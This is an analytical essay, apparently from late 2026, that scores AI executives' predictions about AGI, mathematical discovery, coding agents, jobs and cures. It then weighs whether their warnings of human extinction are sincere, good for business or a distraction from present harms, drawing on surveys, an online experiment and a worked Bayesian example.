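| Suleyman, 2026 | AI will automate most white-collar tasks within 18 months | Second half of 2027 | Not yet due |

Two of the 14 predictions came true, one came true late and three failed. These numbers are not a success rate, because the list consists of famous predictions, which tend to become famous by being bold.

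Altman's "few thousand days" could mean almost any date in the 2030s. Two thousand days from his essay would end in March 2030, three thousand in December 2032 and five thousand in June 2038. As Morris quoted him, Altman wrote only that "it is possible" we will have superintelligence by then. Amodei's "as early as 2026" gives an earliest date but no latest one, so he could not have been wrong.

Amodei and Altman have both made firmer predictions elsewhere. Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* quotes Amodei at Davos in January 2025 as "relatively confident" that models would gradually become better than people at almost everything over two or three years. It also cites a New York Times report that Altman told Trump, shortly before Trump's inauguration, that the industry would deliver AGI during the new administration, which ends in January 2029. Hassabis was still saying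 in the autumn of 2024 that AGI was at least ten years off. By January he had cut this to between three and five years, so his predicted date has been steady only since then.

### A forecast about discovery

Altman made his prediction of novel insights in *The Gentle Singularity* but didn't say how novel they would be. By a loose standard, the forecast was already true when he made it. A month earlier, Google DeepMind had announced that its AlphaEvolve system had found a way to multiply certain small grids of numbers faster than a method from 1969. A stricter test is whether an AI system has since answered a question that good scientists had tried and failed to answer.

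The Riemann hypothesis is such a question. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that the important zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line. Their position governs how the prime numbers are spread among the other numbers. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) recounts how an employee told an unreleased version of Claude to make a serious attempt at a proof. Claude failed, but it raised the proven minimum for the share of these zeros that lie on the line. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged, reasonably at the time, that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier.

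In September OpenAI announced that an internal model had settled a different famous problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The model proved that the equations can break down. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, this was only the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved, each worth a million dollars.

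On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who works for Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that its final theorem was exactly the accepted formal statement of the hypothesis, and several proof checkers, written by different people in different languages, accepted the reasoning.

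Some of this insight may have come from Alpöge, who worked with Claude for months and guided it as an expert, according to a Quanta Magazine report summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). The same report contrasts this with 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. So Altman's forecast holds up even if we don't count results that an expert guided.

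It is a little less clear that the proof counts as an "insight". Alpöge published no readable paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling the ideas will take years. Nobody fully understands the proof yet. But an argument that settles a 167-year-old question must contain something new, even if mathematicians haven't yet identified it.

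OpenAI had expected less than this. Its *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) forecast that AI would be capable of very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. The forecast was too cautious by more than a year, even though OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to exaggerate.

### Code, agents and the research intern

Amodei was less careful about programming. In March 2025 he told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and perhaps nearly all of it within a year. Six months later, in September, most of the world's programmers were still writing much of their own code. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction had come true inside Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. That may well have been so, but he had not limited the original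 claim to companies like his.

By late 2026 AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, but it is less widely used elsewhere. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 25% of American workplaces use AI for any purpose. Among computing and publishing firms the figure is above 60%, so a sizeable minority of even those firms apparently don't use it. These figures don't give AI's share of all code, because large companies write much more code than small ones, but 90% seems unlikely.

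The agents Altman predicted also came late, though not by much. A year after the prediction, Newport found in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that it had failed. He recalled that OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil, had promised a ChatGPT that would do things in the real world, such as filling in paperwork and booking hotel rooms. Among programmers, however, the change was just beginning. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) thought that two models released in November 2025 had crossed an invisible line, after which "a whole bunch of much harder coding problems" came within reach. By September he was writing on his blog that 2026 was the year programming with agents "really took off" at OpenAI and nearly everywhere else.

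OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published that month, has figures that help date the change. At the start of 2026 the company's median researcher made only modest use of coding agents. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Until June the agents ran for fewer total hours than the staff worked. If agents had hardly changed the work of OpenAI's own researchers by the end of 2025, they can't have changed the output of many other companies.

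In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of having an automated research intern by September. Altman had set the goal the previous autumn and said the company might well fail. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company measured the result itself and published this definition when it announced its success.

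The numbers support a modest version of the claim. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), from November, estimates how often agents finish the tasks that researchers give them without any help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

| Type of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
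| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Finishing a third of a day's assignments alone might be acceptable for an intern, who is expected to need help, but not for an employee. In the first report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had needed at least one human intervention. The agents are also much better at some kinds of work than others, with a success rate of 79% in monitoring training runs and 25% in writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, so even a high success rate would not mean that agents could do the same share of all research.

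In the September report, OpenAI calculated that its research organisation used 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this is running time, with 24.8 hours for each eight-hour human workday, added up over many agents working at once. It doesn't mean that the agents did three times as much research as the people.

### Amodei's forecast about jobs

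In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. The one-year mark passed in May 2026, and *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that American unemployment was 4.0% six months later. To reach even 10% by the five-year mark in May 2030, unemployment would have to rise six percentage points in three and a half years.

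The American labour force is about 170 million people. At 4% unemployment, roughly 6.8 million of them are out of work, and at 10%, the bottom of Amodei's range, 17 million would be. To reach 10% on time, unemployment would have to grow by about 10 million people in 41 months, or some 250,000 a month. Goldman Sachs's economists estimated in June that AI was eliminating a net 11,000 jobs a month in the industries it affects, less than a twentieth of that pace.

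Goldman has also counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. Lichtenberg explains that this count leaves out hiring freezes, jobs that companies never advertise and teams that shrink as people leave. It may also include cuts that companies would have made anyway but blamed on AI because it made them look better. The monthly number has not grown steadily. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 announced cuts attributed to AI in May 2026, about 40% of that month's total, but only 1,265 in October.

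The unemployment rate may understate the damage to employment. It fell in November, even though payrolls shrank by 6,000, because about 178,000 people left the labour force. Statisticians don't count people who have stopped looking for work as unemployed. The labour force shrank by a million people over the year. Retirement and lower immigration could account for much of that, so it isn't evidence that AI is displacing workers. But a young graduate who gives up looking for work and goes back to university would also not be counted as unemployed.

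Amodei's warning looks most accurate for young workers. According to *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026), Stanford's Digital Economy Lab found in August that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% below where it would otherwise have been. This is a large effect, but it is well short of the half Amodei warned of, and it concerns only the most exposed occupations, whereas he was speaking of entry-level office work in general.

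Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, quotes Goldman's view that the layoff rate has "remained historically low" and that AI will begin to displace more people in another year or so. New claims for unemployment benefit were averaging 195,000 a week in November, the lowest level on record. Employers are keeping their workers and hiring few new ones, which hurts people looking for a first job but doesn't cause mass unemployment.

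A recession could change this quickly. Joseph Briggs of Goldman, whose forecast Lichtenberg (2026) covers in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, found that companies tend to put off automation until downturns. The share of Americans in routine jobs fell in steps during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover. Briggs thinks that up to 9% of workers could lose their jobs to AI over the whole transition. If they all lost their jobs at once and none found other work, unemployment would reach about 13%, which is within Amodei's range. If the losses were spread over a decade and most of those workers found other jobs, they would barely raise the unemployment rate.

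Amodei now sounds less certain. By May 2026 he was invoking the Jevons paradox, the observation that people may use more of a resource when they learn to use it more efficiently. He suggested that if AI does 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10%". This mechanism, which economists had been raising all along, might make his warning turn out wrong.

### Promises of cures

In April 2025 Hassabis told the American television programme *60 Minutes* that the end of disease was within reach, maybe in the next decade or so. He has better grounds than most for optimism about biology, since he won his Nobel Prize for using AI to predict the shapes of proteins. But The Information's *Why Scientists See AI Leaders as False Prophets* reports on scientists who doubt that AI will cure cancer any time soon.

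The usual objection is that a shortage of ideas is only one of the things holding medicine back. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach patients, often because they don't work in people or are unsafe. Trials also have to run until patients get better or worse, and no amount of intelligence can finish a five-year survival study in one year. If testing and approval take seven years, a drug must enter trials by 2028 to reach patients by 2035. AI would therefore have to find candidates for nearly every disease in the next year or two. Amodei allows for such delays in *Machines of Loving Grace*, though he thinks better drugs would need smaller and quicker trials.

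Hassabis has already pushed back a more modest target. In January 2025 he hoped that Isomorphic Labs, the drug company he founded within Alphabet, would have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of the year. A year later he had moved the date to the end of 2026. Starting a trial is an early step, and his own company has a good deal of control over it.

### Why do they do better on machines than on society?

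The executives have done best when predicting particular things that models would soon be able to do. Altman was right about discoveries, and OpenAI's intern arrived more or less on schedule. Predictions that also required millions of other people to change how they work have turned out worse. Musk's forecasts were purely about capability, but they still failed, because he predicted that AI would surpass humans in general at a time when it was improving very unevenly. In October 2026, half a year after his second deadline, OpenAI's agents were still completing fewer than half of their two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help.

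One explanation is that executives can see further ahead in their own companies than elsewhere. Altman says that OpenAI can look a year or two ahead at its own models. He has no such view of hospitals, insurance offices or how middle managers think, and an executive may know less about these than a labour economist does.

In a November essay that Lichtenberg describes, the political writer Richard Hanania lists eight reasons why a manager might keep employees whose reports a machine could write. They include having people to boss around, having someone to share the blame, and not wanting to feel like a bad guy. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, has a less cynical explanation. He compares a job to a sandwich in which AI shrinks the filling while the bun grows, because people spend more time checking and supervising the work. In either case, an employee might keep their job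 even if a model could match them at every task on the list.

If so, Suleyman's forecast faces a hard test. According to a Fortune headline, he gave *all* white-collar work 18 months. He actually claimed that AI would automate *most tasks* in such work, which leaves room for the human part to grow, as Narayanan describes. To score the forecast in 2027, we will need to know whether he meant that AI *could* do the tasks or that employers would have handed them over.

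### Did outsiders forecast any better?

Many researchers expected AGI much later than the executives did. In the autumn of 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When they were asked about every occupation instead of every task, the date moved to 2116. Since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, the 69-year difference suggests that the researchers' dates don't deserve much confidence either.

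*Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) reports that in another survey, by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, more than three-quarters of respondents thought that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI. This prediction concerns method rather than timing, and it will be hard to score. The laboratories have since relied heavily on training models to reason by rewarding correct answers, and researchers might disagree about whether that counts as a current approach.

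Shorter-range forecasts are easier to compare. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament whose participants included AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The superforecasters saw a 2.3% chance that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts saw an 8.6% chance. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. On mathematics at least, listeners who trusted the executives would have been less surprised than those who trusted either group in the tournament.

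So far, outsiders have predicted AI's effect on jobs better than the executives have. In October 2025, five months after Amodei's warning, Goldman's David Mericle and Pierfrancesco Mei made a forecast that describes 2026 well. They predicted "jobless growth", with few hires, and thought that AI's full effect might not become apparent until a recession.

Barfield reports that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a research programme on AI at Cambridge, suggested an innocent explanation for the gap between the two groups, which is that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to work for the companies that use them. If so, executives would give early dates even if they had no shares to sell. An early date is therefore weak evidence of a sales pitch, though this selection doesn't make the optimists right.

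### What can a record tell us about the speaker?

A forecaster's motives don't determine whether the forecast is right. OpenAI benefited from telling people that AI would soon make discoveries, and AI did make them. Musk has been predicting machines smarter than people since long before he had his own AI company to promote, which suggests he is sincere, but his 2020 and 2024 forecasts both failed.

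Most single results tell us even less than that. Forecasters often use the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability a person gave and the outcome, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it didn't. Lower is better:

score = (probability − outcome)²

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Legg gave AGI by 2028 a 50% chance, so he will score 0.25 either way. His forecast was clear, but its outcome can't show whether he was good at forecasting. For that we would need dozens of his predictions, each with a probability. Most of the other executives in the table gave no number, so their predictions can't be scored this way.

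If the need for money were driving the executives' dates, we would expect those dates to be consistently too early. The dates for code, agents and superhuman intelligence mostly have been. OpenAI's forecast of very small discoveries is an important exception, because it concerned the kind of progress that investors would most like to hear about.

To judge an executive's sincerity, we would have to compare his public statements with what he tells colleagues and how he spends his own money. Altman's reported promise to Trump was firmer than anything he was publishing at the time, but executives also want to persuade a president-elect, so the promise doesn't show what Altman privately believed.

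Repeated predictions deserve suspicion. Axios observed in early 2025 that a few years is a convenient distance for AGI, near enough to tempt people and far enough away that most will have forgotten the promise when it falls due. Musk is the clearest case. At Davos in January 2026, when the deadline he set in 2020 had passed and the one he set in 2024 was about to, he said that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of the year, and would be by the end of 2027 at the latest. A speaker who keeps moving his date may be learning from new evidence, but if so, he should say what he got wrong. The remedy is mostly record-keeping, such as the researcher Lockwood's running list of Altman's and Amodei's predictions.

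OpenAI's next target date is March 2028, by which it aims to have an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision. It has more than a year to publish a test of whether it has succeeded and let someone else administer it.

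## Are warnings of human extinction a sales pitch?

An executive's record on forecasting human extinction can never be scored, because nobody would be left to check a correct forecast. People tend to judge these warnings by the speaker's motives instead. The motives look odd because Altman, Amodei and Hassabis kept building AI after signing a statement in May 2023 that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war.

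The argument resumed in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation on X. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (MPR News, 2026) says he was worried about unsafe practices and about people underestimating what AI can do. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Coxon had insisted that this was not a marketing stunt, but several writers answered that it still worked as marketing.

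Critics of the warnings often run together three claims:

- *Sincerity*: the executives don't believe what they are saying.
- *Benefit*: the warnings help their companies.
- *Distraction*: the warnings draw attention away from harm that AI is already doing.

Any of these can be true without the others. Executives may sincerely fear that AI will cause human extinction, and their warnings may still help sell their products and distract the public from other dangers. We could test their sincerity by looking at the precautions their own companies take, and the effect on sales by looking at the companies' accounts, but to learn whether the public is distracted we would have to ask people. None of these tests would measure the risk of extinction.

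### The charge

Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word *criti-hype* for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". The writer Richard Seymour quotes this definition in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). For example, someone who warns that an app can control our minds has accepted the company's boast about how well the app works. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* traces the word to Vinsel's online post *You're Doing it Wrong: Notes on Criticism and Technology Hype*. As that title suggests, Vinsel was writing about critics, but AI executives often make both the boast and the warning themselves.

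James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, makes the most sweeping version of the charge in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay for the magazine Noema. He argues that executives who warn of catastrophe cast themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians, a role that conveniently requires enormous investment, little regulation and a few people making the decisions. Each company can then justify hurrying by pointing to a less careful rival, so that "speed becomes safety, and caution becomes recklessness". He thinks the attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023 showed that the only motive was profit. OpenAI had recruited its staff with talk of saving humanity, yet they threatened to leave unless Altman returned, and Microsoft offered to hire them. The episode does show who held power at OpenAI, but it is poor evidence of what Altman believed about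 extinction.

Seymour, in Jacobin, grants that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. Hubinger puts the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10%. Seymour argues that this danger is the justification for continuing to build AI, because conscientious people must build it before unscrupulous ones do. On this account, the warnings can work as promotion even if everyone making them is sincere.

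Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, similarly calls the warnings part of the sale, "intentional or not". Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have both been considering stock-market listings worth a trillion dollars. Companies at that price need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and a machine that could end civilisation could presumably also handle everyday tasks such as answering email. The technology critic Paris Marx (2026) likewise argues, in the subtitle of *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, that tales of rogue AI agents impress potential investors.

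The charge also comes from inside the industry. Jensen Huang told CBS there was a "0% chance" that the world would end by 2030. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) quotes him saying of people who build AI while predicting disaster that he doesn't know their motives but assumes they have some. A few days later he called fears of extinction a "distraction" (Ruberry, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*).

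The critics therefore mostly agree that the warnings are good for business but disagree about whether the speakers mean them. The term "criti-hype" doesn't help settle that disagreement. It is also limited because even a true warning about a powerful technology advertises its power. A doctor who says that a painkiller is strong enough to kill may also be telling addicts something they want to know, but the warning is still correct. To show that an alarm feeds on hype, a critic has to show on technical grounds that the technology can't do what people fear.

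### Do the executives mean it?

Some executives gave much the same warnings before they had anything to sell. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) links to a 62-page record of an October 2013 discussion in which Amodei debated strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, and others. Amodei had no job in technology at the time. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he feared an arms race in which developers neglected safety, and hoped that they could be made to cooperate. He still makes that argument, now as a call for the whole field to slow down.

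Altman's early warning is slightly weaker evidence, because he may already have had an organization like OpenAI in mind at the time. In February 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". OpenAI did not exist until December, but he was helping to set it up by the summer. That June he joked in public that AI would most likely end the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

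Altman's tone changed as OpenAI grew. Just before his brief dismissal in November 2023, he said that he didn't think we were all going to go extinct and that "it's going to be great". *The Intelligence Age*, from September 2024, doesn't mention extinction. By September 2026 he was echoing Amodei's calls for caution, according to Hong. He may have been responding to the evidence each time, since ChatGPT turned out to be fairly obedient and the systems of 2026 are far more capable. But his public statements also fit another explanation, that he was responding to whoever he needed to persuade.

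People's motives for giving a warning are easier to judge when they give up money to do it. Mills (2026) revealed in *Scoop* that Coxon gave up his equity to leave Anthropic. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to promise not to criticise it, although the refusal could have cost him $2 million in shares, according to Alexander. Both men evidently meant what they said, but they were departing employees, and the chief executives have kept their shares.

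Former employees can still tell us what their colleagues believe. Gary Marcus thinks the idea that AI will kill everyone by 2030 is absurd, but in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he notes that Coxon spent about three years at the two companies, mostly at OpenAI, and can presumably report what many people there think. If fear of extinction is common among the staff, an executive who only pretended to share it would have to keep up the act in front of people who discuss the subject every day. Some could manage that, but it is simpler to assume that the executive shares the fear.

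Executives also don't all react alike. Alexander quotes a New Yorker account of a 2017 presentation at OpenAI by Page Hedley, an ethics adviser whom Amodei had hired. Hedley proposed a coalition of laboratories to avert a catastrophic race. He recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. The claim that "the executives don't believe it" is therefore too broad to be worth defending. It is probably false of Amodei, whose views were on record well before he had a company, and nobody outside OpenAI can say with much confidence whether it is true of Altman.

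### Do the warnings pay?

A warning could help a company with customers, investors, recruits or governments. Later sections deal with governments. The argument that warnings help is weakest for customers. Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, imagines a salesman for a microwave oven that cooks perfectly but also paralyses the buyer's whole family, and might do worse. Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, imagines Ford publishing a glossy report on the risk that its pickup trucks will burst into flames, while regretting that it can do nothing as long as less cautious carmakers exist.

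Both comparisons overlook the fact that the abilities that would make an AI system dangerous, such as planning for days, writing software and finding its way around obstacles, also make it more useful. A truck that catches fire is no better at carrying things. A warning about AI therefore implies something flattering about its performance, while a warning about burning trucks does not.

Even so, the companies don't seem to think that warnings of extinction sell subscriptions. Serazio studied more than seventy recent television commercials for AI and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. Companies use in their advertising what they believe will sell, and AI ads show people using it to run a book club or write a fan letter.

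Investors are a more plausible audience, because a fund that depends on a few enormous successes may take "could end the world" as a sign of a huge market. But investors also have to consider that a frightened government might delay the product, restrict it or make its maker liable for damage. It isn't obvious in advance whether these risks would outweigh the appeal of a huge market.

Until at least the end of 2024, most other technology chiefs played down the dangers of AI. This is indirect evidence against the idea that extinction warnings are a sales pitch, because if they were good for business, we would expect most chiefs to join in. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told Wired in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up". Jeff Bezos called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped. Huang told The New Yorker that AI was no different from how microwaves work. When an interviewer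 asked Zuckerberg in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he chose "more hysterical".

There are exceptions. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the 2023 statement, and Pichai said on American television that humanity might at some point lose control of AI. Zuckerberg's own chief AI officer, Wang, now doubts that people could control a vastly superior machine. But the loudest warnings have come from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, which were set up to build advanced AI.

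Zuckerberg's private behaviour is more revealing than his answer to the interviewer. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook might harm the world. He, at least, thought the warnings were bad for his business. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) observes that tobacco and energy executives likewise typically played down the dangers of their products.

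This is good evidence against a plot by Big Tech as a whole, but weaker evidence about the specialised laboratories. Meta and Amazon have large existing businesses that new laws could damage, while a young laboratory mostly has the promise of what it will build next. Alarm might therefore help Anthropic raise money even if it made Meta lose money. The pattern could also have a simpler cause, which is that people already worried about AI were the most likely to found companies devoted to making it safe.

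Timing doesn't settle the question either. Altman sounded most relaxed in 2023 and 2024, when investors were pouring money into OpenAI, which counts against the sales theory. But the much louder warnings of autumn 2026 came as OpenAI and Anthropic were considering going public, which fits it well. A better test would compare what investors were willing to pay shortly before and after a warning. Huang's remark about quantum computers moved share prices within a day, but OpenAI and Anthropic won't have a daily public share price until they list.

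Critics should hold Huang to the same standard as Amodei, since Nvidia would lose orders if laboratories slowed down. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, points out that only weeks before his "0%" statement, Huang had said laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, but Huang hardened his tone about a week after Amodei publicly asked for a slower pace.

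### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

The complaint became prominent in 2023, when the editors of *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The essay *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes this line. O'Sullivan lists harms he thinks we are overlooking: devices that time the movements of Amazon's warehouse workers, software that sends police to particular neighbourhoods, and the trauma of badly paid people who view images of abuse so that AI systems can learn to recognise them. He also asks why anyone would reorganise the workplace if work is about to disappear. These harms are real and don't require superintelligence, but that doesn't show that people would be doing more about them if executives stopped talking about extinction.

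Swoboda and colleagues, most of them philosophers, reconstruct the argument with two premises so that each step can be examined. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the March 2023 letter calling for a pause, so he also has a stake in the debate.

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects: (a) it increases hype and investment; (b) it lets technology executives dominate debates on policy while they argue for regulating themselves; (c) it lets companies steer public discussion towards the future; and (d) it leads politicians to focus their proposals on future AI.
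2. If it has those effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. To test the first premise, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect has happened, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, while warnings of extinction multiplied. But ChatGPT would explain both. More investment could also pay for work on present problems as well as future ones. The paper is fair to say there is no evidence that the warnings caused the boom, but they may still have contributed to it.

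Technology executives are prominent in these debates, but academics, politicians and campaigners also signed the 2023 statement. Rich industries also tend to influence governments whatever they talk about. The paper concedes that executives who lobby for self-regulation could well distract from present harm, but argues that companies in most industries lobby for it, and that believing in grave danger is normally a reason for more oversight.

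*Steering the discussion.* The paper's best counterexample comes from Google. In February 2024 Pichai called historically inaccurate pictures from its Gemini model "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline. Evidently, present failures do get a company's attention when they embarrass it. This is less reassuring about O'Sullivan's examples, because warehouse workers and content moderators are not customers, and harm to them may not embarrass anyone. The paper also cites whistleblowers who alleged in 2024 that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from reporting safety risks to regulators. A company that wanted the public to dwell on future danger would have had little reason to use such agreements.

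*Politicians' attention.* California Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the reverse of what we would expect if the argument were right. But this is only one state in one year, and the next section covers other legislatures.

The second premise is that the total amount of attention is fixed, so time spent on extinction is taken from something else. Swoboda and colleagues answer that concern about one risk can increase concern about others, and cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald in which interest in AI ethics held steady or grew as talk of extinction spread. They accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing biased material from training data might be a high priority for someone worried about discrimination but almost useless against a rogue superintelligence.

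They judge the distraction argument "largely unsupported", which seems right for the argument as they state it. But their version is harder to defend than it needs to be, because its second premise bases the conclusion on all four effects together. A critic could drop three of them and say only that scarce research money or committee time has gone to future risks, and most of the paper's objections would no longer apply.

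Scholars who make this charge also have trouble proving it. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two databases for articles on AI and existential risk, found 233, and narrowed them to 81 peer-reviewed papers, each read by at least two of them. They found many bold claims with little support, and not much about infrastructure, politics or corporate power. They also conclude that such speculation hinders the regulation of present harm, but they would need to study regulators, not just papers, to show that. They credit Marc Andreessen with helping to bring existential risk into American policy, which is odd because he lists "existential risk" among the ideas he calls the enemy in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*.

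### Testing distraction on readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, directly tested whether such stories make ordinary people care less about present harm. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total and registered their hypotheses in advance. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

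The researchers divided participants into four groups. One read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and the fourth read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the texts would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

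The frightening headlines made people more worried about catastrophe. On a scale of 1 to 5, they raised ratings of AI's ability to cause it by 0.28 in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen compared with the group that read nothing.

| Rating of immediate harms | First measured | Repeated in Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
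| Capability (1–5) | +0.18 in Study 1 (adjusted P below 0.01) | +0.12 (adjusted P = 0.22) |
| Impact (1–10) | −0.42 in Study 2 (adjusted P = 0.051) | +0.11 (adjusted P = 0.67) |
| Likelihood (1–10) | +0.36 in Study 2 (adjusted P = 0.37) | +0.07 (adjusted P = 0.71) |

The P value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference, and the adjustment allows for the few striking results that anyone testing many hypotheses will find by luck. Researchers usually want a figure below 0.05. The fall of 0.42 in the second study points towards distraction and only just misses that threshold, but it did not appear in the larger third study, where the estimate was slightly positive. Five of the six estimates in the table are above zero.

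The impact scale may not have worked well. Participants rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate risks, although human extinction would surely matter more than a biased hiring program. In every group in the third study, participants thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause immediate harm than catastrophe.

So the simplest version of the claim, that readers who hear about extinction stop caring about deepfakes or lost jobs, looks wrong. But five headlines are far less exposure than years of coverage. Participants could also rate every risk as worrying, whereas a funding agency with a fixed budget has to choose among them. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to institutional agendas,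 funding and regulators' attention. Studying those would require following budgets and staff over several years.

### How much is an interested warning worth?

If an executive profits from warning us, how much should his warning change our minds? The following numbers are invented for illustration.

Imagine that you think there is a 20% chance that AI poses a serious danger of extinction. An executive with shares to sell would warn you with probability 0.8 if the danger were real. Because warnings are also good for business, he would warn you with probability 0.6 even if it weren't. In 1,000 situations like this, the danger is real in 200, and he warns in 160 of those. It is unreal in 800, and he warns in 480. You therefore hear 640 warnings, of which 160 are correct:

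belief after the warning = 160 ÷ (160 + 480) = 0.25

His warning raises your estimate from 20% to 25%. If he had no motive and only a 0.1 probability of raising a false alarm, the same warning would raise it to 67%, so the motive removes most of the warning's value as evidence.

If an executive would warn of extinction equally often whether or not the danger was real, a reader who had put the risk at 20% would have no reason to change that estimate. The reader should go below 20% only if the executive is more likely to warn when there is no danger, and hardly any critics argue that. Concluding that the warning is false because he profits from it is therefore a mistake in arithmetic as well as in logic.

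The same calculation works for reassurance. If a chip seller would say all is well with probability 0.9 when that is true and 0.8 when it is false, his "0%" should lower your estimate of the risk from 20% to about 18%.

A second executive's warning would add less than the first, because the heads of the laboratories have read the same books, hired from one another and faced the same investors. If the two warnings were independent, hearing both would raise your estimate to about 31%. Since they partly overlap, the estimate should be lower.

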